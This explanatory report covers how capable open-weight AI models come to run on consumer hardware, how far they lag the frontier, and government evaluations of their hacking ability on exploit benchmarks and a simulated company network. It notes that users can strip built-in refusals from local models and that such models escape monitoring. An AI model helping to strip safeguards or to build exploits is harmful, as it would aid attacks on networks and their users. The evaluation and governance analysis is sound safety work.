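# What follows for safety and governance when yesterday's frontier AI runs on consumer hardware

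## What it takes to run a capable model on your own machine

A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, predicting each piece from the text so far. Most people use such models over the internet. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run in data centres, and the user's machine does little more than send the question and display the answer. A local model runs entirely on the user's phone, laptop or desktop, and needs no internet connection once the user has downloaded it.

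In October 2023, Mistral 7B was among the best models that would fit on a gaming graphics card. It scored 18% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which blind guessing earns 25%, according to figures compiled by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. In 2026, Qwen, the model-building team at the Chinese company Alibaba, reported a score of 89.2% for Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on the same card.

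People have ordinary reasons to run models locally. *Local AI Governance* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives the examples of researchers who anonymise radiology reports without sending them to an outside company, and lawyers who fear losing privilege over anything a cloud service logs. Local models also have no usage fees, and nobody can withdraw them. But most of today's protections against AI misuse run on the servers of the companies that run the models, so they don't apply to a model on someone's own machine.

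### Parameters, weights and the download

A model's parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. They range from a few billion in a small model to hundreds of billions in a large one. In training, the developer feeds the model huge amounts of text and adjusts the weights after each batch to improve its predictions, which takes large clusters of specialised chips. Running the finished model uses the weights without changing them and takes far less computation. A home computer can therefore run a model it could never have trained, because the training has already been done elsewhere and the resulting weights are stored in a file.

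The first important distinction is who holds that file. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and sells access, while the developer of an open-weight model publishes them for anyone to download, run and modify. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, Justin Cappos, a security researcher at New York University, compares a model to a helper. He says some companies control all of a customer's interactions with the helper, while other helpers "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

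### Memory is the main limit

Taking the helper home requires somewhere to put it. To work at a tolerable speed, a model's weights must sit in fast memory close to the processor, and the amount needed follows from a simple formula:

memory in bytes ≈ number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish weights at 16 bits each, so a model with 30 billion parameters takes 60 GB. That does not fit on NVIDIA's most powerful gaming card, the RTX 5090, which has 32 GB of memory (NVIDIA, *GeForce RTX 5090* product page).

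Quantization gets around this by storing each parameter with fewer bits, which amounts to rounding. At 4 bits, the same 30 billion parameters take 15 GB and fit on the card with room to spare. Even rounding this coarse mostly doesn't wreck the model. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the download page for a 29.6-billion-parameter model released in August 2026, offers two compressed versions. The 19.7 GB file loses 0.2% of the original's average accuracy across 15 benchmarks, and the 16.8 GB file loses 1.0%. Meta made these measurements itself, and an average can hide a larger loss on a particular task. Both files are a little larger than the formula predicts because practical schemes keep some of the numbers at higher precision. Epoch AI uses 0.54 bytes per parameter as a typical figure, compared with the ideal 0.5.

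Besides its weights, a running model must keep in memory intermediate results for every token (a short word or a fragment of a longer one) of the conversation so far. Epoch AI allows about 7 GB for these results, known as the "KV cache", in a conversation of 8,000 tokens, plus about 2 GB of overhead. It concludes that a 24 GB card can hold a model of up to 27 billion parameters and a 32 GB card one of up to about 40 billion. Newer designs need far less memory for the cache. In Muse Glimmer, only 13 of the 52 layers keep results for the entire conversation, and each of those stores 512 numbers per token. At 2 bytes per number, that comes to less than 2 GB for a conversation of 131,072 tokens, the length of a long novel. This is one reason Meta can offer the smaller file to owners of 24 GB cards even though the model exceeds Epoch AI's ceiling for them.

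The largest models are still too big for a single consumer graphics card. At 4 bits, the weights alone of a model with 753 billion parameters take up about 377 GB, which requires the memory of twelve RTX 5090s.

### Speed depends on how fast memory can be read

Fitting the model is necessary, but a model that produces a word a minute is of little use to anyone. To generate each token the processor has to read every weight it will use, and it does very little arithmetic with each one. Reading, therefore, sets the pace:

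tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review* puts the card's memory bandwidth at up to 1.8 terabytes per second. Dividing that by the 16.8 GB size of Meta's file gives a ceiling of about 107 tokens per second. Meta measured 74.9, or 70% of the ceiling, which is much faster than anyone reads. On laptops, which have slower memory, the same model generated 23.7 tokens per second with Apple's M4 Max and 26.6 with the M5 Max.

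There are two ways to increase speed without buying faster memory. One is to generate several tokens each time the weights are read. Meta supplies a tiny companion model that predicts the next 16 tokens at once. The main model checks all the predictions together and keeps those it would have produced itself. Output quality stays the same, and average speed on the RTX 5090 rises to 233.4 tokens per second. The speedup on the laptops is smaller, at 1.5 to 1.8 times.

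The other way is to read fewer weights for each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups, called "experts", and a small routing component selects a few of them for each token. Qwen3 30B-A3B, for example, has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion per token. At 4 bits, that means reading roughly 1.6 GB per token, which raises the theoretical maximum speed on an RTX 5090 from about a hundred tokens per second to over a thousand, though actual speeds are well below that.

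This design does not save memory, since the next token may need any of the experts. Epoch AI notes that mixture-of-experts models outperform ordinary ("dense") models with the same number of active parameters but underperform dense models with the same total. The total matters more on a home machine, which probably explains why developers still build dense models for this market. Examples include Qwen3.8-27B and, as Raschka points out in *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Muse Glimmer. Sokhansanj describes software that can run mixture-of-experts models too large for the graphics card by keeping part of the model in ordinary, cheaper memory, though they run more slowly.

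### Where small models get their ability

A 27-billion-parameter model from 2026 is much better than one from 2023, partly because data and training methods have improved. Another reason is distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one.

Muse Glimmer is a distilled version of Muse Spark, a closed model that Meta offers only through its own service. According to the business technology outlet Verdict, which summarises Meta's account of the training, the small model spent the first and longest phase learning from Muse Spark's "logits", the scores that the large model assigns to every possible next token. Each example teaches more than ordinary text would, because the scores also show which other tokens would have been reasonable and by how much. Later phases added long agent-style tasks, further distillation and training by trial and error.

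A cruder form of distillation uses only the teacher's written answers, so people other than its developer can do it without access to the model's inner workings. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek took existing small models and trained them further on text written by its large R1 model. Epoch AI's table allows a rough before-and-after comparison. Qwen2.5 32B scored 47% on GPQA Diamond, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers scored 62% and takes up no more memory.

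### Three tiers of hardware, and what they cost

The machines people own fall into three tiers under these formulas. The table shows the size of the weights alone (parameters × bits ÷ 8) and includes a server-sized model for comparison.

| Hardware | Example | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | Hunyuan 4B | 4.2 billion | 2.1 GB at 4 bits |
| Good laptop, or one 24–32 GB gaming card | Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 13.5 GB at 4 bits |
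| Same | Muse Glimmer | 29.6 billion | 14.8 GB at 4 bits |
| Workstation with a 96 GB card | Muse Glimmer, uncompressed | 29.6 billion | 59 GB at 16 bits |
| Several servers' worth of chips | A very large open-weight model | 753 billion | 377 GB at 4 bits |

The phone tier is the weakest. Hunyuan 4B, an August 2025 model from the Chinese company Tencent, scored 61% on GPQA Diamond but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge and reasoning on which larger models of its time scored around 80%. Epoch AI warns that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, which would produce uneven scores like these.

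Most of the argument will be about the middle tier. Qwen's own table compares Qwen3.8-27B with Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model that Anthropic released in February 2026. The small model trails on HLE, a very hard exam across many subjects (30.8 against 40.0), and on tasks in a computer terminal (73.0 against 78.2). It leads on SWE-bench Pro, a test of real software repairs (61.7 against 53.4). But Qwen ran its own model on a corrected version of the test and used Anthropic's published score for Opus, so that lead deserves little trust.

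On Epoch AI's assumptions, a 96 GB workstation card can hold a 4-bit model of about 160 billion parameters. It can also run Muse Glimmer uncompressed, for which Meta recommends 64 GB. But Meta's compression reduces quality so little that buying the card to run the uncompressed model is hardly worth the money.

The hardware has also become expensive. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Price Jumps to $13,250* traces the price of that 96 GB card from roughly $8,000 at launch to $13,250. The RTX 5090 launched in January 2025 at $1,999. By late 2026 it sold for about $6,900 according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* (2026), and for $9,400 in the United States according to TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5080 Super rumor suggests it's now delayed* (2026), which relies on price checks by the hardware site TechSpot. TechSpot looks for the cheapest card in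 stock in each country, so the higher figure does not come from counting premium versions. Prices have risen because AI data centres are buying up memory chips, and the manufacturers expect supply to stay tight for years. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports that graphics card prices in general rose 35% in three months.

Because of the shortage, someone who has to buy a card in late 2026 pays several times its launch price, so running powerful AI at home does not simply get cheaper. But the shortage doesn't affect people who already own a card or laptop that can run these models, and they can switch to each new, better model of the same size for free.

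### Open-weight does not mean local

Many "open" models are far too large to run at home, though press coverage often suggests that anyone can. DeepSeek-R1, whose release in early 2025 made open-weight models famous, needs multiple servers in a data centre, as Sokhansanj explains. Anyone may download it, but most people would have to rent machines to run it. The line between home and data-centre models is somewhat soft, because hobbyists have run heavily quantized versions of R1 on expensive consumer hardware, but the 753-billion-parameter example shows that the largest models far exceed what a normal desktop can run.

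Whether an open-weight model runs on rented servers or on a local machine makes a large difference for governance. In both cases the developer can no longer see how the model is used, but rented servers still involve an identifiable hosting company that bills the user. Sokhansanj similarly observes that data centres require investment and a physical presence, both of which make oversight easier. A local model has no such intermediary. Evidence that a huge open-weight model can do something dangerous does not yet show that a model running on a laptop can, though much of the public debate treats it as if it did.

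### The argument to be tested

Official assessments of AI risk tend to look at the most advanced systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), who wrote the second *International AI Safety Report* with advisers from over 30 countries, concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of capability. Sokhansanj's complaint is that safeguards and laws built around that frontier silently assume a data centre. Put as a chain of premises, the case for worrying about local models runs like this:

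1. Capability per parameter keeps rising, so the best model that fits a given home computer approaches, after some delay, what only frontier models could do before.
2. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, copies spread and nobody can recall them all.
3. Nobody monitors a model that runs on its user's own machine, and the user can remove its built-in refusals.
4. Laws that single out models by the amount of computation used in training miss models small enough to run at home.
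5. Therefore hazardous abilities that companies now keep behind monitoring and restricted access will, in time, escape both the companies' control and the law's.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions beyond the four premises above. The first is that small models retain hazardous abilities along with benign ones, which tests of science questions or software repair do not establish. The second is that control over the model is what currently limits harm. If an attacker's main obstacle is the lack of a laboratory or practical skill, or if a search engine already provides the same help, the added danger could be small even if all four premises are true. Sokhansanj concedes that direct evidence about the misuse of local models is limited and that his account of the risks extrapolates from AI in general.

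## How long frontier ability takes to reach a home computer

The case for worrying about local models starts with how long they take to match the closed frontier. Epoch AI, using data up to August 2025, estimated this lag at 6 to 12 months. Comparisons from 2026 put it at about 5 to 15 months, depending mostly on the tests used.

### How Epoch AI measured the local lag

Epoch AI looked for the record-holders on four measures among open-weight models small enough for the best gaming graphics card of the day. Two of the measures are multiple-choice tests, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. The third is LM Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers. The fourth is the Intelligence Index, a single score that the company Artificial Analysis calculates from the many tests it runs on each model.

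It then fitted one straight line through the local records over time and another through the records of frontier models of any size, and averaged the distance between the lines. Local models lagged by 6.3 months on the Intelligence Index, 7.3 on MMLU-Pro, 7.4 on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 on LM Arena. The Intelligence Index includes MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, so these aren't four independent results. The lag was roughly seven months on exam-style tests and roughly a year when ordinary users did the judging.

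In July 2025, for example, Qwen released Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, which scored 53 on the Intelligence Index as it then stood. It was the first local model in Epoch AI's table to match OpenAI's o1, which had scored 52 in December 2024, a little under eight months earlier. Models with similar composite scores can still be good at different things, and on GPQA Diamond the Qwen model scored 71% to o1's 75%.

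### Matches from 2026

Adding newer scores to that table would be misleading, because Artificial Analysis replaces its tests as models master them, and scores from different versions of the index can't be compared. For example, a Qwen model nearly eight times the size of the one above, from the same month, scores only 30 on the version in use in April 2026.

In that April version, Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) puts Google's Gemma 4 31B at 39, the same score as OpenAI's GPT-5 on its low reasoning setting, and Qwen3.5 27B at 42, the same as GPT-5 on medium. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Gemma 4 in April 2026, so the local model was eight months behind. The lag could be longer, because a closed model released before GPT-5 may already have scored 39.

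Epoch AI has a second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which works better when the tests change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method. A statistical model estimates every AI model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale, so models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. In Epoch AI's table, Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B has an ECI score of 145.0 in April 2026. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, a year earlier. Gemma 4 31B scores 142.4, a level that o1 passed in December 2024.

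So the same Gemma model is eight months behind on one measure and more than fifteen months behind on the other. Measurement error explains only some of this difference, since closed models passed even the top of Epoch AI's 90% interval for the model, 144.2, a full year before Gemma's release.

The shortest apparent lag is one month. In August 2026, Willison (2026) noted in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* that the small Qwen model had tied with GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model that was a month old. However, Luna is the weakest of the three GPT-5.6 models in Epoch AI's table, so the tie does not show that Qwen had reached the frontier. GLM-5.2, a 753-billion-parameter open-weight model, provides a better comparison. It scored one point more than Qwen3.8-27B in August and had previously matched GPT-5.4, a frontier model from March. That puts the local lag at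 a bit over five months, assuming that GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.2 stayed level as the index changed.

| Local model | Yardstick | Closed model at that level | Local lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-2507, July 2025 | Intelligence Index, 2025 version | o1, December 2024 | 8 months |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | Intelligence Index, April 2026 version | GPT-5 (low), August 2025 | 8 months or more |
| Gemma 4 31B, April 2026 | ECI | o1, December 2024 | 15 months |
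| Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, April 2026 | ECI | o3, April 2025 | 12 months |
| Qwen3.8-27B, August 2026 | Intelligence Index, August 2026 version | GPT-5.4, March 2026 (by way of GLM-5.2) | 5 months |

### From closed to open, and from large to small

Frontier ability usually reaches a home computer in two steps. First, a developer publishes a large open-weight model that catches up with the closed frontier. Then a model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card gains the same ability.

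Epoch AI measured the first step, the open-weight lag, for each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. It took the best open-weight model available that day and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three between January 2023 and October 2025. This test is generous, because Epoch AI resampled the benchmark scores many times and counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it came out ahead in just 5% of the samples. Requiring the open-weight model's central estimate to be higher raises the lag to six months. The average gap in scores, 8 ECI points, also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and takes about seven months to gain 8.

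Lags on the Intelligence Index are shorter. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies the June 2026 version of the index to models of all dates and finds GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind GPT-5.4. The widest gap it finds is 9.8 months, between Claude 3 Opus and DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities.

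The second step has been quick on the Intelligence Index. Qwen published a 397-billion-parameter model in February 2026 that scores 45, and two months later Qwen3.6 27B scored 46 on the same version of the index. GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.8-27B are also two months apart. The step takes longer on the ECI. o3 passed the 145.0 mark in April 2025. The first large open-weight model to pass it, Kimi K2 Thinking from the Chinese company Moonshot, did so seven months later, and Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B took another five. The split between the two steps is uncertain because a DeepSeek model fell 0.04 points short of the mark in September. Counting that model would move more than a month from the first step to the second.

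The second step is probably short because a company can start distilling a large model as soon as it exists. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*, a newsletter article, calls Qwen3.8-27B a distilled descendant of the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen3.8-Max, and Qwen released both in August 2026. Muse Glimmer skipped the first step because it was distilled from a closed model. Large open-weight releases are therefore likely to give a couple of months' warning of local ones at best, and sometimes none.

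### Two years on the same laptop

Another way to see the trend is to hold the machine fixed and track what it can run. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026), a community article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, does this for the most expensive MacBook Pro on sale, which had 128 GB of memory throughout. At roughly six-month intervals, it identifies the best open-weight model that would fit and generate at least five tokens per second, and uses that model's existing score on version 4.0 of the Intelligence Index.

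| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Llama 3 70B | 10 |
| October 2024 | Qwen 2.5 72B | 16 |
| March 2025 | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 |
| October 2025 | gpt-oss-120B | 33 |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 47 |

The third row is odd, because a laptop that could run a model scoring 16 in October could still run it in March. But the overall rise is real and large, and it came in two jumps. The first came with gpt-oss-120B, a mixture-of-experts model from OpenAI. It uses only 5.1 billion of its 117 billion parameters per token, so it runs several times faster than the dense 70-billion-parameter models it replaced. The second came in April 2026, when DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.6 27B came out within days of each other.

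DeepSeek V4 Flash fits into the laptop only if most of its weights are rounded to about 2 bits, and it still fills 81 GB. Qwen3.6 27B takes 15 GB and scores 46, one point less. The author concedes that the index measures full-precision models on servers and that heavy rounding degrades DeepSeek more than Qwen, so the smaller model may well be the better one on a laptop. By spring 2026, then, having 128 GB rather than a 24 GB gaming card made almost no difference on this index. Large open-weight models did score higher, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gives the best of them 54, compared with 60 for the leading closed model, GPT-5.5.

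The article derives a "doubling of intelligence" every 10.7 months, twice the pace of Moore's law, from the rise in index scores over two years, from 10 for Llama 3 70B to 47 for DeepSeek V4 Flash. This misreads the index. As Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains, the score is a weighted average over a chosen set of tests, so the ratio between two scores depends on how hard those tests are. If Artificial Analysis gave half the weight to easy questions that every model gets right, Llama 3 70B would score 55 and DeepSeek V4 Flash 73.5, and the doublings would disappear without either model changing. Unlike a transistor count, a test average has no true zero and cannot double indefinitely.

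The article projects a score of about 75 for May 2027, but one doubling every 10.7 months would take the score from 47 to 102 by then, above the index's maximum of 100. The defensible way to read the series is by dates and ranks, which show that an unchanged laptop went from running models far below the frontier to running models that trail it by 13 points on a demanding set of tests.

### How fast models shrink

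Another way to measure progress is to track how small a model can be and still reach a fixed score. In *Small models, big threats*, a preprint from the research institute RAND, Puri (2026) used results for more than 5,000 open-weight models from a public leaderboard on Hugging Face. Each model's score was its average on six tests of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. For a given score, Puri took all the models that had beaten it by a given date and recorded the 25th percentile of their sizes. For a score of 35%, that size fell about tenfold in a year.

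The preprint dates from January 2026, but its data are older. According to Epoch AI, the leaderboard closed in February 2025, so the "past year" that Puri measures ended before most of the models discussed here existed. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%. The method also has a weakness. People upload thousands of modified copies of small models, and enough of these would lower the size of the smallest quarter even if nobody had shrunk the best models.

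Still, separate research found nearly the same rate. *The Desktop Frontier*, a conference talk (Osman, 2026), draws on a study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* of 51 open-weight models, which found that the number of parameters needed for a given performance halved about every three and a half months. That is an elevenfold reduction over a year. The study tested base models, before the training that turns them into assistants, on five older benchmarks, so neither result establishes the rate for long agent-style work in 2026.

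The shrinking appears to have continued. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gave K2 Horizon 7B a score of 263 on the company's newer Progress Index, against 254 for the seven-month-old Gemma 4 31B. K2 Horizon is less than a quarter of Gemma's size, about the reduction Puri's rate would predict for the interval.

### Reasons to distrust a short lag

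All these figures come from tests that developers know about in advance and can train for, so Epoch AI thinks the real-world lag may be somewhat longer than its estimate of 6 to 12 months. The LessWrong post *how far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers haven't seen, and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap between open-weight and closed models by almost a factor of two. The private results might slightly overstate the gap, since researchers often test open-weight models through outside hosting companies, some of which may run them badly. If the factor is right, Epoch AI's four-month figure would be closer to eight months.

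Qwen3.8-27B also lost ground when the tests changed. In August it tied with GPT-5.6 Luna at 52 points on the index. On a later version, Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B vs GPT-5.6 Luna* shows 34 for Qwen and 37 for Luna. After a further update, Qwen scores 20. The scores fell only because the tests got harder, but the three-point gap could come from tuning to the old tests or from new tests that happen to reward skills a larger model has.

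Small models fall short most clearly on factual knowledge. On Artificial Analysis's test of recall, which penalises wrong answers, Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 and Gemma 4 31B scored −45, while GPT-5 scored −10 at both of the settings that the two models had otherwise matched. The 397-billion-parameter Qwen scored −30. Facts take up room in the weights, and more reasoning can't recover a fact that the model never stored. In the same comparison, Qwen3.5 27B beat GPT-5 at agent-style work, 55 to 46. Ability in reasoning and tool use therefore reaches home computers sooner than knowledge of obscure facts, although a local model with internet access can look some of those facts up.

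Performance on long tasks is harder to judge from average scores, because errors compound. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes a hundred-step task without error in 37% of attempts, and one that gets 98% right does so in only 13%. A difference that barely shows on a benchmark of short questions can decide whether an agent is useful. Osman, who runs a company that sells local AI, says that no local model worked properly inside the coding agent Claude Code until mid-2025 and that one gaming card is now enough, but he gives no success rates.

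Long tasks also strain the hardware. Reasoning models can average 20,000 tokens per answer. With a conventional design, an answer that long needs more than twice the cache memory that Epoch AI's size limits allow for. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* reports that generation on recent MacBooks slows by 30 to 50% beyond about 10,000 tokens. Qwen3.8-27B reaches its high scores by reasoning at great length. On its top setting, it takes 29 minutes per index task on a server producing 64 tokens per second, and would take more than an hour on a laptop producing 25.

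Quantization is a smaller problem. A dense model usually loses 1 to 3 index points when its weights are rounded to 4 bits, according to the laptop article. The series rises by about 1.5 points a month, so that loss sets a home user back by about two months at most.

A bigger limitation is that the lag measures when a good enough model exists for a given amount of memory, not whether people can afford the memory. An RTX 5090 cost under $2,500 when Epoch AI published its result, but much more by late 2026. Older cards remain useful, though. Osman still uses RTX 3090s, which came out in 2020 and have 24 GB of memory. They can run the 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, and he says they now sell for more than their original price.

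### When today's frontier might arrive

In mid-2026, Osman predicted that a model as capable as GLM-5.2 would run on a single 32 GB RTX 5090 by late 2027, and he called this conservative. Within about two months, the prediction had nearly come true on the Intelligence Index, where Qwen3.8-27B scored within one point of GLM-5.2. The evidence on recall and private tests suggests both that he was somewhat too cautious and that the one-point difference understates the gap between the models.

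However, GLM-5.2 was never at the frontier. The highest-scoring model in Epoch AI's data up to mid-August 2026 is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a closed model released that June, with an ECI of 162.5. Simple extrapolation gives a range of dates for when a local model could reach that level.

| Assumption | One 32 GB card | 16 GB of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2025 lag of 6 to 12 months still holds | December 2026 to June 2027 | April to December 2027 |
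| Local models keep gaining 13 ECI points a year | August 2027 | December 2027 to February 2028 |
| Same, but public tests hide half of the open-weight lag | March 2028 | July to September 2028 |

The 13 points a year in the second row is the pace from Gemma 3 27B in March 2025 to Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B in April 2026, nearly equal to the frontier's 14. Local models have stayed a fairly constant distance behind the frontier on this measure. The third row adds seven months to the time that large open-weight models took to catch o3, doubling it.

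With 16 GB of memory, Epoch AI's formula leaves room for about 12 billion parameters, compared with 27 to 40 billion on the larger cards. At a tenfold reduction in size per year, models would take four to six months to shrink that much. A laptop with 16 GB in total shares that memory with the operating system, so it would need an even smaller model or a cache that uses less memory.

The middle row seems the most reasonable single guess, because it uses recent models and the measure least affected by changes of test. All three rows depend on distillation continuing to work as well as it has, and on companies continuing to publish the weights of their best small models, a business decision that Qwen, Google or Meta could reverse. The rows forecast only a benchmark score, and the local model that reaches 162.5 will probably know fewer facts than Claude Fable 5 and break down sooner on long tasks.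 Epoch AI adds that closed developers sometimes hold back their strongest models, so the lag behind the best models inside the laboratories is longer than any of these figures, which count only from public release.

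## Hacking ability in downloadable models

Benchmark forecasts don't show whether dangerous skills will reach home computers on the same schedule as harmless ones. For hacking, the evidence about large open-weight models is good. In government tests, the best of them trail closed models by about four to seven months. One released in August 2026 writes the most serious kind of attack code about as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had considered too risky for general release. But the models in those tests are far too large for a gaming graphics card, and there is much less evidence about the models that do fit.

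A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could misuse, and an exploit is code that misuses it. The worst exploits let the attacker run any program on the victim's machine. Finding flaws and exploiting them are separate skills. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) concludes that models were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and that Mythos Preview's clear advance was in exploiting them.

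### Seventy short tasks and one long attack

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. In July 2026 it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first analysis of the open-weight lag, based on two kinds of test.

The first is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting flaws, analysing compiled programs, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI grades the tasks by the human experience they require. Eighteen require a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 require one to three years in the field, 19 require three to ten years, and 8 require more than ten.

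The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which puts the lag at four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

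The second test is a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to one point in the network and must plan and carry out the rest of the attack alone, in 32 steps across about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. It ran each model ten times, with a limit of 100 million tokens per run.

On the long attack, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the frontier of hacking ability even when new. DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on this attack was therefore longer than AISI's headline figure of 4 to 7 months.

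The open-weight models were also much cheaper. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 $6.12, while Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 and DeepSeek V4-Pro $0.28. For the price of one full Opus run, an attacker could run DeepSeek V4-Pro 71 times, though the extra tries would help less on a monitored network, where each failure risks detection.

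AISI's network has no such monitoring, no human defenders and no defensive software, and setting off an alert has no consequences. The results therefore overstate what any of these models could do to a well-run company. This overstatement applies to open and closed models alike, and it affects estimates of the absolute danger more than estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI also did little to tune its setup to the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

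AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found a four-month lag, using different tests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model's hacking ability as similar to that of Opus 4.6, and its overall ability as similar to that of GPT-5.2, which was released in December 2025. GLM-5.2 was therefore closer to the frontier in hacking than in overall ability.

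### The hardest exploit work

Closed models had moved ahead of Opus 4.6 by the time it was matched, which makes the result less alarming. ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, tests models on 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a version with the flaw, along with the fix that removes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The score counts how many of 16 capabilities the exploit achieves, from triggering the fault to running arbitrary code. In CAISI's July assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% and Mythos Preview, a closed model, scored 57.2%.

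Models differ most in their ability to exploit a flaw to run arbitrary code. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, reported that Mythos Preview did this for 21 of the 41 flaws. One other model did it for two, with the help of proprietary software around it, and the rest did it for none.

In July the two governments' institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a new Moonshot model, before the company had published its weights. According to UK AISI / CAISI (2026), Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI's own figure for GLM-5.2 two weeks earlier was almost three points lower, so small differences on this test mean little. The leading closed American models scored far higher, averaging 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They achieved arbitrary code execution on an average of 20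 out of 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none.

Kimi K3 did better on AISI's simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading closed models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs, while the strongest closed models complete six or seven in ten. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

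Kimi K3 had strong general scores but was very weak at exploits, and The Decoder suggests that distillation explains the gap. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain little exploit work to learn from. This explanation is conjecture based on an accusation, but if it is right, Anthropic's safeguards slowed the spread of exploit skills while Claude Fable's other abilities were passed on to Kimi K3.

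### GLM-5.3 catches up with Mythos Preview

The gap did not last long. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests of it in September. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). On 100 tasks from an Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 succeeded 4% of the time and Mythos Preview 6%. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.6, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved none of those tasks, according to *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026).

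Chance alone could explain both differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview. If the 410 attempts were independent, the 95% interval for the first difference would range from GLM-5.3 doing six percentage points worse to doing three points better. The true interval is wider, because repeated attempts at the same flaw tend to succeed or fail together.

Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and it gains if customers and governments come to see open-weight rivals as dangerous. But other testers point the same way:

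- Z.ai's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.3 is 54.4%, as eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. That is close to the 57.2% that CAISI measured for Mythos Preview.
- CAISI calls GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking so far and puts it about four months behind the leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
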